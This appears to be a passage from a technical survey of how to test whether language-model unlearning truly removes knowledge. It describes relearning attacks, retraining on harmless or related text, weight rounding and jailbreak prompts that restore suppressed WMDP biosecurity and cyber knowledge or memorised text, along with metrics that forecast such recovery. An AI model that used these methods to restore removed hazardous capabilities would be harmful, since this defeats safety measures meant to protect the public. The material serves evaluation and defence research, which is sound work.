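The attack works as a test only if the facts are not guessable from one another. Suppose that the training data say Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and the test asks when Franco, who ruled Spain before him, died. A model could work out the answer from the training data, and getting it right would be no evidence of a failure to unlearn. The four datasets avoid such overlaps in different ways:

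| Dataset | Contents | How the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the twentieth century and their dates | Main training |
| MMLU | Exam questions, sorted into ten groups of subjects with little in common | Main training |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 or so biology and cybersecurity questions, after strict removal of overlapping ones | Main training |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Fine-tuning |

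Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of stating it. Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes, and reported the best result, averaged over two choices of held-out facts. Reporting the best result suits a test of what an adversary could achieve, but picking the best of many scores also raises the result a little by luck.

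They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy after the same retraining}}$$

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. Retraining the original model too is important, because practice with multiple-choice questions could raise its score as well.

For facts learned in the main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, counting only versions of the model that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so strongly that accuracy on the material to be kept dropped to 25%, most of the forgotten dates came back.

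They also checked that the test detects suppression when it is certain to be there. They taught a model the random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the knowledge still had to be in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays the model was meant to forget and was 82% on others. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy to 83% on those left out of the retraining, the same level as on birthdays they had never tried to unlearn.

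### Correcting for guesses

Simple division exaggerates recovery, because even a model that has forgotten everything will guess some answers. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that, after identical retraining, the original model scores 70% on the held-out facts, the unlearned model 64%, and a never-taught model 30%. Simple division gives 64/70, or 91%. A fairer calculation subtracts the never-taught score from both:

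$$\frac{64-30}{70-30} = \frac{34}{40} = 85\%$$

The correction is small here because so much came back. It matters more when unlearning has worked. If the unlearned model had scored 30%, the same as the never-taught one, division would still give 43%, but the corrected figure would be zero. It also matters more when the questions are easy to guess. If the never-taught model had scored 60% in the original example, division would still give 91%, but the corrected figure would be only 40%.

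The corrected figure is also less stable. Deeb and Roger report an uncertainty of up to 5.5 percentage points in their accuracies. In the example with a never-taught score of 60%, an error of that size in the unlearned model's score would move the corrected figure by 55 points. A tester therefore needs either questions that a never-taught model can't guess or a very large number of questions.

### Facts taught by fine-tuning

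The random birthdays gave a different result from the other datasets. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, as expected after fine-tuning on the birthdays, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31%. Gradient difference and training on incorrect answers may therefore have removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays.

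Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in its main training. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can therefore make unlearning look stronger than it would be in practice. This is a problem for testers because they can get a reference model that was never taught TOFU's invented facts, which are added by fine-tuning, but not one that was never taught the hazardous knowledge from main training.

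The warning depends on a single dataset, and an earlier flaw in that dataset is a reason for some caution. In an earlier version of the paper, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the forgotten birthdays. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer's question, most of the recovery with the two methods disappeared, which reversed the conclusion.

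### When the training teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that relearning tests may teach a model the knowledge they are supposed to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors and used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though the fictional authors are separate people and learning about some should not help with the rest.

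The model could not have remembered anything about these authors, so it must have picked up patterns in the questions. For example, the right options might tend to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones. This is a guess, but language models wrote TOFU and could easily have introduced such patterns. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would wrongly conclude that it had kept the facts.

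Testing on held-out facts therefore answers the objection only when someone has also run the test on a model that never learned those facts. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays, where accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. They could not do it for the Years, MMLU and WMDP questions, because they had no model trained without that knowledge. Those results depend instead on careful selection of the facts.

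Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators limit the information a test adds and report it as a budget. Their example is an attack that optimises a 100-token prompt. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can hold $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000$, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the prompt could contain those answers. But a prompt optimised on fewer than ten questions has no obvious way of encoding the answers to the rest. For relearning, the amount of data also matters less than whether it helps with the test questions.

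Data format can also cause errors. Feng and colleagues unlearned biology from one model using multiple-choice questions and from another using documents, then retrained each on both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. Retrained models regained their original accuracy on WMDP when scored by the most probable answer letter, but not when scored by the most probable answer text, especially after unlearning with NPO. In some tests, part of the recovery may therefore be a relearned habit of choosing the right letter.

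A relearning test can avoid teaching the model anything by using no real data. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) do this for image classifiers in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. They generate random feature vectors and pass them through the unlearned network's last layer. If the network confidently assigns a vector to a retained class, they keep that label, and they label the uncertain vectors as the forgotten class. Retraining only the last layer on these vectors substantially restored recognition of the forgotten class for several unlearning methods.

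Even this attack needs a baseline, for the same reason that Gao and colleagues' probes did, so Dehghani and colleagues subtract the result for a network retrained without the class. After this subtraction, only some of the methods that had seemed to leave the class recoverable still did.

### Recovery from harmless text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested what they call benign relearning, which is retraining a model on text that is related to the forgotten material but doesn't contain the answers. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset. They retrained it on questions about these authors that never mentioned certain book titles, then asked for the titles. In another, they retrained a model on Harry Potter text that never named Hermione Granger, then asked questions whose answer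 was her name.

Retraining brought back the missing words in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been light, but less often after longer unlearning. On TOFU, recovery declined after about 40 retraining updates, so a tester who measured it only at the end of a long run would have underestimated it.

The experiment most relevant to safety used WMDP. Hu and colleagues picked 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge that didn't answer any test question. They fine-tuned unlearned models on this text and gave them 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 10.

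| Unlearning method | Zephyr-7B: unlearned | Zephyr-7B: retrained | Llama-3-8B: unlearned | Llama-3-8B: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| KL minimisation | 2.19 | 6.14 | 2.61 | 3.93 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 1.38 | 3.47 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 | 1.06 | 3.43 |

Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 5.92 and Llama 3.69. These results show that training on a little harmless text can undo the visible effect of unlearning, but they are weaker evidence of how much hazardous knowledge survived. Some retrained models scored higher than the original, so the training must have added something, perhaps general knowledge of the subject or a greater willingness to answer. The judge also scored each reply's relevance to the question, so a model that had been writing gibberish would gain points by becoming fluent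 again. Giving the original model the same training would have helped to separate these effects, and giving it to a model that had never learned the material would have helped more.

Hu and colleagues' test of copyrighted text is more convincing. They made Llama-2-7B memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned it, and retrained the model on general facts about the main characters. For 15 passages of 80 words, they gave the model the first half and compared its continuation with the real one. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.84 before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered it to 0.19, and retraining raised it to 0.78. With NPO, it fell to 0.03 and rose to 0.72 after retraining. General facts about the characters can't teach a model the exact wording of a novel, so much of the text must have remained in the weights.

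A simpler experiment suggests why retraining on related text can restore forgotten knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it forget the lists. When they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark", the model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again. After 17 updates, it did so in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names improbable but had not broken the link between them, so restoring the first name also brought back the second.

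### Why similar sentences bring facts back

The experiment with names suggests that the training text needs to share a subject with the forgotten text. The BLUR benchmark seemed to confirm this, as text close to the forgotten subject restored more than distant text. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR had trained for one pass through sets of different sizes, so models received more updates from the larger sets. Scores also went up and down during training. When Yoon's team gave every set the same number of updates and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

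Yoon and colleagues then separated the effect of subject from that of sentence structure. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors and tested it on questions that asked for an author's full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions in the same form as the test ("What is the full name of the author born in...") but about authors the model was supposed to remember. They measured similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer one, and subtracting the result from 1, so identical sentences score 1. The questions in the same form scored 0.45 against the test questions, and those about the same authors scored 0.23.

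After all three unlearning methods, questions in the same form about other people restored more of the names than questions about the same authors. After 50 updates of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored nothing, even after long retraining, while questions about other people restored names within a few updates. Only the questions about the same authors contained the forgotten names, so the other set could not have taught them to the model.

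The reason seems to be that unlearning had mainly suppressed the answer's template. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", only the name is secret, and the rest is template. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on each part and found that unlearning raised it more on the template than on the name. Questions in the same form quickly restored the template, and the model could then produce the name.

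They suggest paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the method can't succeed just by suppressing one template. After 50 unlearning updates on paraphrased questions, the retraining that had worked before recovered no names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, averaging 0.31 on the retain set compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. But the retraining questions no longer resembled the questions used for unlearning, so an adversary with more varied data might do better. TOFU's answers are also unusually repetitive, and templates may matter less for facts that appeared in thousands of different training documents.

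The most obvious training data may be the wrong choice for a relearning test. A tester who retrained the model only on questions about the forgotten authors would have seen no recovery and might have concluded that the names were gone.

### Directions that unlearning leaves almost unchanged

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain fast recovery in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* by looking at which parts of a model's internal vectors change. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set, recorded the outputs of its feed-forward blocks and applied principal component analysis. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation between texts, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

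Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning mostly changed them back, often by more than 90%. The few changes along minor components were more likely to last. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning reverses along component $k$:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variation along the component, $T$ is the number of relearning updates, and $c$ is a constant. If ten updates reverse 90% of the change along the strongest component, they would reverse only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variation. Changes along the strongest components probably reverse faster because many texts share those components, so training on almost any of these texts pushes the model back in the same direction. The derivation treats the model as roughly linear, which is reasonable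 for small changes but less so for long training.

Xiao's team used this to design minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the internal vectors before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward blocks to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones on forget-set text, and CIR removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on held-out facts before and after retraining, using Deeb and Roger's design.

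| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not retrained | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1% | 25.9 → 66.7% | 27.9 → 63.4% |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6% | 26.7 → 49.8% | 33.0 → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8% | 29.9 → 58.8% | 27.0 → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2% | 22.1 → 29.7% | 32.7 → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6% | 22.8 → 26.4% | 25.9 → 30.9% |

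NPO's result on biology is higher than the original model's, so the original needs the same retraining before the two are compared. RMU's result on biology was lower, but RMU also seriously damaged the model's general knowledge, reducing its score on a test of it from 65.1% to 45.5%. Combining all three techniques kept that score at about 64%.

The last row also helps answer the objection that models learn the answers from the retraining data. The models in that row were retrained on the same data as the NPO models, but on both WMDP sets they stayed within about seven points of the 25% expected from guessing, while the NPO models rose to 57.1% and 66.7%. A model therefore seems to learn little about the held-out questions from the data alone, unless the new method also makes the subject harder to learn.

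CIR accounts for much of the improvement. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between accuracy before and after retraining, which MCU reduced from 17.0 to 5.7 points on cybersecurity. About half of this reduction came from higher accuracy before retraining, since accuracy after retraining fell by only 5.6 points. A score below chance before retraining, such as CIR's 20.2%, makes the gap overstate how much knowledge was recovered. Accuracy after retraining better measures what an adversary would get.

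They also tried an attack designed against their own method, in which the adversary trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal vectors. Accuracy on the held-out facts was still only 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology. This attack is a useful stress test, but it isn't realistic, because anyone with the original model would have no need to attack the unlearned one.

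### When retraining recovers nothing

As with changes to hidden states, a failed relearning test shows only that this attempt did not bring the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, with many more learning rates and training lengths than in their other experiments. Some settings raised accuracy to the level the original model reached with the same training. After a smaller search, a tester might have reported that RepNoise had worked.

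Even a wider search can't prove that the facts are gone. Retraining on some facts recovers others because the same change in the model tends to hide many of them. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, reversing the change for some might do nothing for the rest. The test would then find none of the remaining facts, even though the model still contained them. A fair report of a failed attempt to recover facts therefore includes the data, the number of updates and the range of learning rates, so that readers can judge how hard the tester tried.

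The design also doesn't extend easily from facts to skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which doesn't divide into independent pieces because practising one part helps with the others. They removed skill-based questions from WMDP for the same reason. An attacker may well need such skills from a model, like working out why an experiment failed, and a test on held-out facts can't show whether unlearning has removed them.

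## Measures of the weight change that forecast relearning

The result of a relearning test depends on the training settings, and no finite set of runs covers every setting an adversary might choose. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, for example, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to make a small Llama model forget 20 of TOFU's fictional authors, which lowered its extraction strength on them to 0.035. They then retrained it for one pass on the forget set and retain set together. At one learning rate the score rose only to 0.047, but at double that rate it reached 0.461. At a still higher rate, plain gradient descent recovered nothing, while the Adagrad optimizer raised the score to 0.597.

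Each relearning run also takes time. The shortest that Chen and colleagues report took about half an hour on a one-billion-parameter model and over an hour on a 14-billion-parameter one. A measure that only compares the weights before and after unlearning takes seconds or minutes, and the tester doesn't have to choose a particular attack. But testers still have to check the measure's forecasts against real relearning runs, so it can't guarantee anything about attacks that nobody has tried.

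### Weight distance in image classifiers

The simplest measure is weight distance. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_u$ are the weights before and after unlearning, it is

$$\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i}\right)^2}$$

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues linked this distance to relearning in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025, revised January 2026). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and made them forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. They chose atypical pictures because a network can usually recognise a typical aeroplane picture it has never seen, so forgetting one makes no visible difference. A network retrained from scratch without the atypical pictures classified slightly less than half of them correctly.

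They then trained each unlearned network for ten more passes on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on those pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100% with several methods, including SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers, which works on hidden states much as RMU does. The retrained network stayed near 50% after the same extra training, so the rise must have come from information that unlearning had left in the weights. When the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes, the retrained network's accuracy stayed very low, but many unlearned networks again came close to 100%.

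Membership inference did not predict this, since its accuracy was 51.6% on the SCRUB network and 52.2% on the retrained one, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

The vulnerable networks had moved only a short distance from their original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, in general, methods resisted relearning better when they moved the weights further. They hypothesize that a network that stays close to its original weights can easily return to them.

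Their second measure was linear mode connectivity. The tester mixes the two sets of weights as $(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_u$, raises $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and tracks the mixture's accuracy. If the accuracy collapses along the way, a barrier separates the two networks. They found a barrier for the retrained network but not for the SCRUB network. Distance was the more reliable measure, though, and the barrier may be useless for language models. Chen and colleagues found no barrier in any of 42 unlearned Llama models, even though the models had recovered to very different degrees.

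Siddiqui and colleagues used the finding to design unlearning methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training it on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set with an added reward for moving away from the original weights. Both methods resisted relearning much better than the earlier ones. After Weight Distortion, a network recognised 45.8% of the forgotten pictures, and relearning on the retain set raised this only to 58.6%.

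The methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Weight Dist Reg, with the same settings, also became vulnerable again on a network with twice as many parameters. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect this is a matter of tuning.

### Distance without forgetting

Weight distance can be misleading because almost any change to a model increases it. Chen and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without trying to make it forget anything. They then trained it further on the retain set, as in their relearning tests. The table compares this noisy model with one treated by their own unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which sets selected weights to zero.

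| Model | Weight distance | WMDP-Cyber before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Random noise | 404 | 56.2% | 53.5% |
| FRP | 443 | 42.9% | 41.7% |

The noisy model had forgotten almost nothing, so it had nothing to regain during relearning, and its score fell by more than the pruned model's. Yet judged by distance, it looks nearly as safe as the pruned model. Noise is also the first step of Weight Distortion, where it helped to erase the forgotten pictures. The same kind of weight change can therefore accompany forgetting in one network and not in another, and distance alone doesn't show whether a network has forgotten.

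### The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap

Chen and colleagues propose looking at which weights changed instead of how far they moved. Their Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) is high if unlearning changed mainly the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$, where the weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$. The tester runs the original model on 128 short texts from each set and records the typical size of every input, $x_j^f$ on the forget set and $x_j^r$ on the retain set. Each weight then gets two importance scores:

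$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. $F$ is large for a big weight whose input is active mostly on forget-set text, and $R$ is large for one whose input is active mostly on retain-set text. The tester squares the change in each weight to get $D_{ij}=(W_{u,ij}-W_{0,ij})^2$ and calculates

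$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

with each cosine taken over all the scored layers at once. The cosine is close to 1 if the largest changes fall on the most important weights, and it ignores the overall size of the update.

For example, a layer might have two weights, both equal to 1. The first has an input of size 4 on forget-set text and 1 on retain-set text, and the second has the reverse. Then $F=(4,\,0.25)$ and $R=(0.25,\,4)$. If unlearning changes only the first weight, by 0.5, the two cosines are 0.998 and 0.062, and FRAG is 0.94. If it changes both weights by 0.5, the cosines are equal and FRAG is 0, even though the weight distance is larger (0.71 against 0.5). Subtracting one cosine from the other exposes random damage because noise affects both kinds of weight equally. In the tables Chen and colleagues publish, which multiply FRAG by 100, it was 0.39 for the noisy Qwen model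 and 9.20 for the pruned one.

The reason to expect a link with relearning lies in how training changes a weight. If $L$ is the loss and $y_i$ is the layer's output, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,x_j$$

If an input is zero on all the retain-set text, the gradient for the weights that multiply it is zero too. An adversary who trains only on that text can't move those weights, so the changes unlearning made to them remain. The argument is much weaker against an adversary who also has forget-set text, because training on it makes these inputs active again. The argument is also first-order, meaning it describes one small training step. Over a long run, other weights change and so do the inputs.

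Another weakness is that real inputs are rarely exactly zero. Most of these experiments use the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move about as far as weights with larger gradients.

### How well the gap forecasts recovery

Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on 30 models that had unlearned TOFU authors, covering five unlearning methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of Llama. They trained each model for one pass on the forget set and retain set together, the case where their argument is weakest, and measured the rise in extraction strength. They calculated the rank correlation between the FRAG score and this rise, which would be −1 if a higher score always went with less recovery.

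The reported correlations are −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for weight distance. FRP was built on the same idea as FRAG, so including the six FRP models might have made FRAG's correlation stronger. Without them, the reported correlations are −0.74 and −0.10, respectively.

These figures probably overstate FRAG's correlations. Chen and colleagues also publish the scores of the individual models. Correlations calculated from those scores match both published figures for distance but are only about −0.6 and −0.3 for FRAG. Rounding in the published scores can explain only a small part of the difference. FRAG still forecasts relearning better than distance does on the recalculated figures, but without FRP neither forecasts it well.

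FRAG is good at separating selective updates from dense ones, which change nearly all the weights a little. FRP models scored between about 2 and 6, and models treated with an older pruning method scored between 0.2 and 1.6. NPO, RMU and gradient difference, which are all dense, scored below 0.02. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks dense methods only coarsely, but their averages suggest that it ranks these three in the wrong order on both sizes of Llama. RMU had the highest FRAG and recovered the most, while NPO had the lowest and recovered the least. A developer who used FRAG to choose between RMU and NPO would therefore have picked the one that recovered more.

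The correlation also depends heavily on how importance is defined. When Chen and colleagues replaced the input sizes with Fisher information, the correlation on the 15 smaller models became +0.57, so models with higher scores tended to recover more.

RMU's results also show why a forecast would be useful. The table gives extraction strength on the forgotten authors, averaged over the three forget sets, before relearning and after one pass on each kind of data.

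| Model | Before | Retain set | Forget set | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Llama 1B, never taught | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3B, RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3B, never taught | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |

Before relearning, the larger RMU model scores about as low as a model that was never taught about the authors. Training on the retain set or the forget set alone changes this only modestly. On the largest forget set it changed almost nothing. The RMU model scored 0.058 after the retain set and 0.075 after the forget set, compared with 0.064 and 0.075 for the never-taught model, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the RMU model had forgotten. Training on both sets together then raised its score to 0.810. The training data contained the answers this time, but the never-taught model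 reached only 0.075 on the same data, so nearly all of the rise came from information still stored in the RMU model.

RMU also did badly on WMDP-Cyber. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 44.6% to 27.0%, but training on the retain set alone raised it back to 42.4%.

FRAG forecasts how much a model will regain, not how much it still knows. The pruned Qwen model had the highest FRAG in its comparison and regained nothing, but it had answered more than 40% of the WMDP-Cyber questions correctly all along. Its score on a test of general knowledge had dropped from 78.8% to 66.8%. A developer would need to read FRAG alongside both scores.

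### Rounding the weights

Rounding the weights, or quantization, is a way to test an unlearned model without any training. Companies and hobbyists do it routinely to make models smaller and faster. A model normally stores each weight in 16 bits, and 4-bit rounding leaves only 16 possible values for the weights in a group. With $N$ bits, a common scheme uses steps of size

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

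and moves every weight to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$. Suppose that the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits the step is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. With 8 bits the step is about 1.56. If unlearning changed a weight from 30 to 33, 4-bit rounding turns both values into 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits they become about 29.7 and 32.8, and most of the change survives.

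Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can undo unlearning. They point out that unlearning methods barely change the weights, because they use small learning rates and penalize harm to the retain set. In their experiments on MUSE, models unlearned with such a penalty kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter books matched the original text, scored by word overlap out of 100.

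| Model | Not rounded | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty on changed outputs | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, penalty on changed outputs | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Never-taught reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Rounding adds no data, so it can't teach a model the text of a novel, and a clear rise after rounding is unusually clean evidence that unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. Some of the rise may reflect general ability, because rounding also undoes the damage that unlearning did elsewhere. The model in the second row also improved on questions about its retain set, from 33.7 to 51.3, but better general ability wouldn't enable it to recite the books. The model trained with gradient ascent without a penalty stayed at zero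 after rounding, but the unlearning had destroyed it.

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured the weight changes in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned news articles. About 83% of the weights hadn't changed, and the average change was 0.00003. With their 4-bit rounding step of 0.268, more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning. The overlap would probably be lower in practice, because they used one step size for a large number of weights, while common rounding schemes set a much finer step for each small group.

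Later results on rounding depend more on how the rounding is done. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) made a model unlearn authors in the TOFU benchmark by training adapters, which are small matrices added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapters raised accuracy on the forgotten authors from 2.8% to 26.2% after gradient ascent and from 0.8% to 15.1% after gradient difference. When they merged the adapters into the model before rounding it, the effect disappeared.

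They also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but their figures cast doubt on this. The models rounded to 8 bits all scored exactly zero on the forgotten authors, including an NPO model that had scored 63.6% before rounding and 61.3% with 4 bits. Finer rounding is unlikely to erase knowledge that coarser rounding preserved, so the 8-bit simulation was probably faulty.

Several newer methods pass the test or come close. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after 4-bit or 8-bit rounding. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for reciting forgotten news articles by only 4.7 points, to 5.8, but raised the score for knowing their content by 9.4 points, to 28.8. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that looks for weights that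 can shift slightly in any direction without bringing the forgotten material back. Khan and Sohel tried a similar method, and their model scored below 5% on the forgotten authors at every precision, but it also scored below 5% on the authors it was meant to remember.

Passing the rounding test is weak evidence that a model will resist relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues rounded their image classifiers and recovered none of the forgotten pictures at any precision that left the network working, yet the same kinds of network returned to nearly 100% accuracy on those pictures after training on the retain set. Rounding reveals updates that are too small to survive it, so a method can pass by making larger changes without removing the knowledge. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, on private data, changing how the model picks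 its output words recovered far more than rounding did.

### Looking for a concept in the weights

Weight distance and FRAG describe the update but don't identify the knowledge itself. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) look for weights that encode a particular concept and check whether unlearning changed them.

Like Shone and Dunlap, Hong and colleagues work with the fixed vectors that feed-forward neurons add to the hidden state. They multiply a neuron's vector $v_j$ by the output matrix $W_U$, as the logit lens does with a hidden state. The result, $W_U v_j$, gives every token a score that doesn't depend on any prompt. For one vector in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B-chat, the top tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Vol" and "wand".

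The model has about 350,000 such vectors. Hong and colleagues used a simple score to discard some, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the others expressed a concept, and reviewed the best ones by hand. They then added noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the model got worse at questions about its concept but not about others. This left 105 concept vectors in Llama and 180 in another model, OLMo-7B.

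To test an unlearning method, they compared each vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They also used ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers before and after. The table shows results for Llama. For the last row, they damaged only the known concept vector, as a check rather than a practical method.

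| Method | Similarity of top tokens | Answers on the concept | Answers on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.372 | 0.449 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.392 | 0.471 |
| MEMIT, with flattened probabilities | 0.813 | 0.159 | 0.539 |
| Damage to the concept vector | 0.022 | 0.588 | 0.678 |

Gradient difference and NPO changed the answers a lot but replaced only one or two of the vector's top 200 tokens. The vector still encoded the concept, but its average activation on questions about the concept fell slightly, from 2.50 in the original model to 2.14 after gradient difference. Two jailbreak prompts raised it to about 3.1. When Hong and colleagues damaged the vector, jailbreaks recovered very little about the concept in Llama, even with settings that left most of the model's other answers intact.

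This is good evidence of suppression for the concepts in the benchmark, but those concepts aren't a representative sample. Hong and colleagues chose concepts with one clear vector, and many other concepts are probably spread over many weights. They also attacked the models with prompts rather than further training, so the link to relearning is plausible but untested.

An unchanged vector therefore suggests that the model has not forgotten the concept, but a change to the vector is little evidence that it has. Damaging the vector left the model's answers about the concept fairly close to the originals (0.588), so other weights must hold much of the same knowledge. A developer who knew which vectors would be inspected could also pass the test by damaging only those.

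## Which tests predict recovery

Researchers usually try a new test on their own models, which makes its results hard to compare with those of other tests. Some studies have run several tests on the same models, but they measured three different things. Detection is whether a test can detect knowledge that the researchers know is in the model. Stability is whether the test's score remains sensible after someone rounds the model's weights or retrains it. Prediction is whether the score before an attack forecasts how much knowledge the attack will recover. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs prediction, and a test can do well on detection and stability without predicting recovery.

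### Detecting facts that are certainly there

To measure how well a test detects knowledge, a researcher needs to know what the model was taught. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million). Kaleem invented 156 people, gave each a birth city from a list of 12, and taught the models about 108 of them. The models then had to forget 48 of these people and remember the other 60. The 48 people the models were never taught about served as controls.

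The never-taught reference model was trained the same way, but without the 48 people in the forget set. Kaleem also made suppressed models by applying NPO with the lower layers frozen, so that only the last layer or the top quarter of the network could change. The frozen layers computed exactly what they had before unlearning, so these models still held the facts, although they answered at most 15% of the questions about them correctly.

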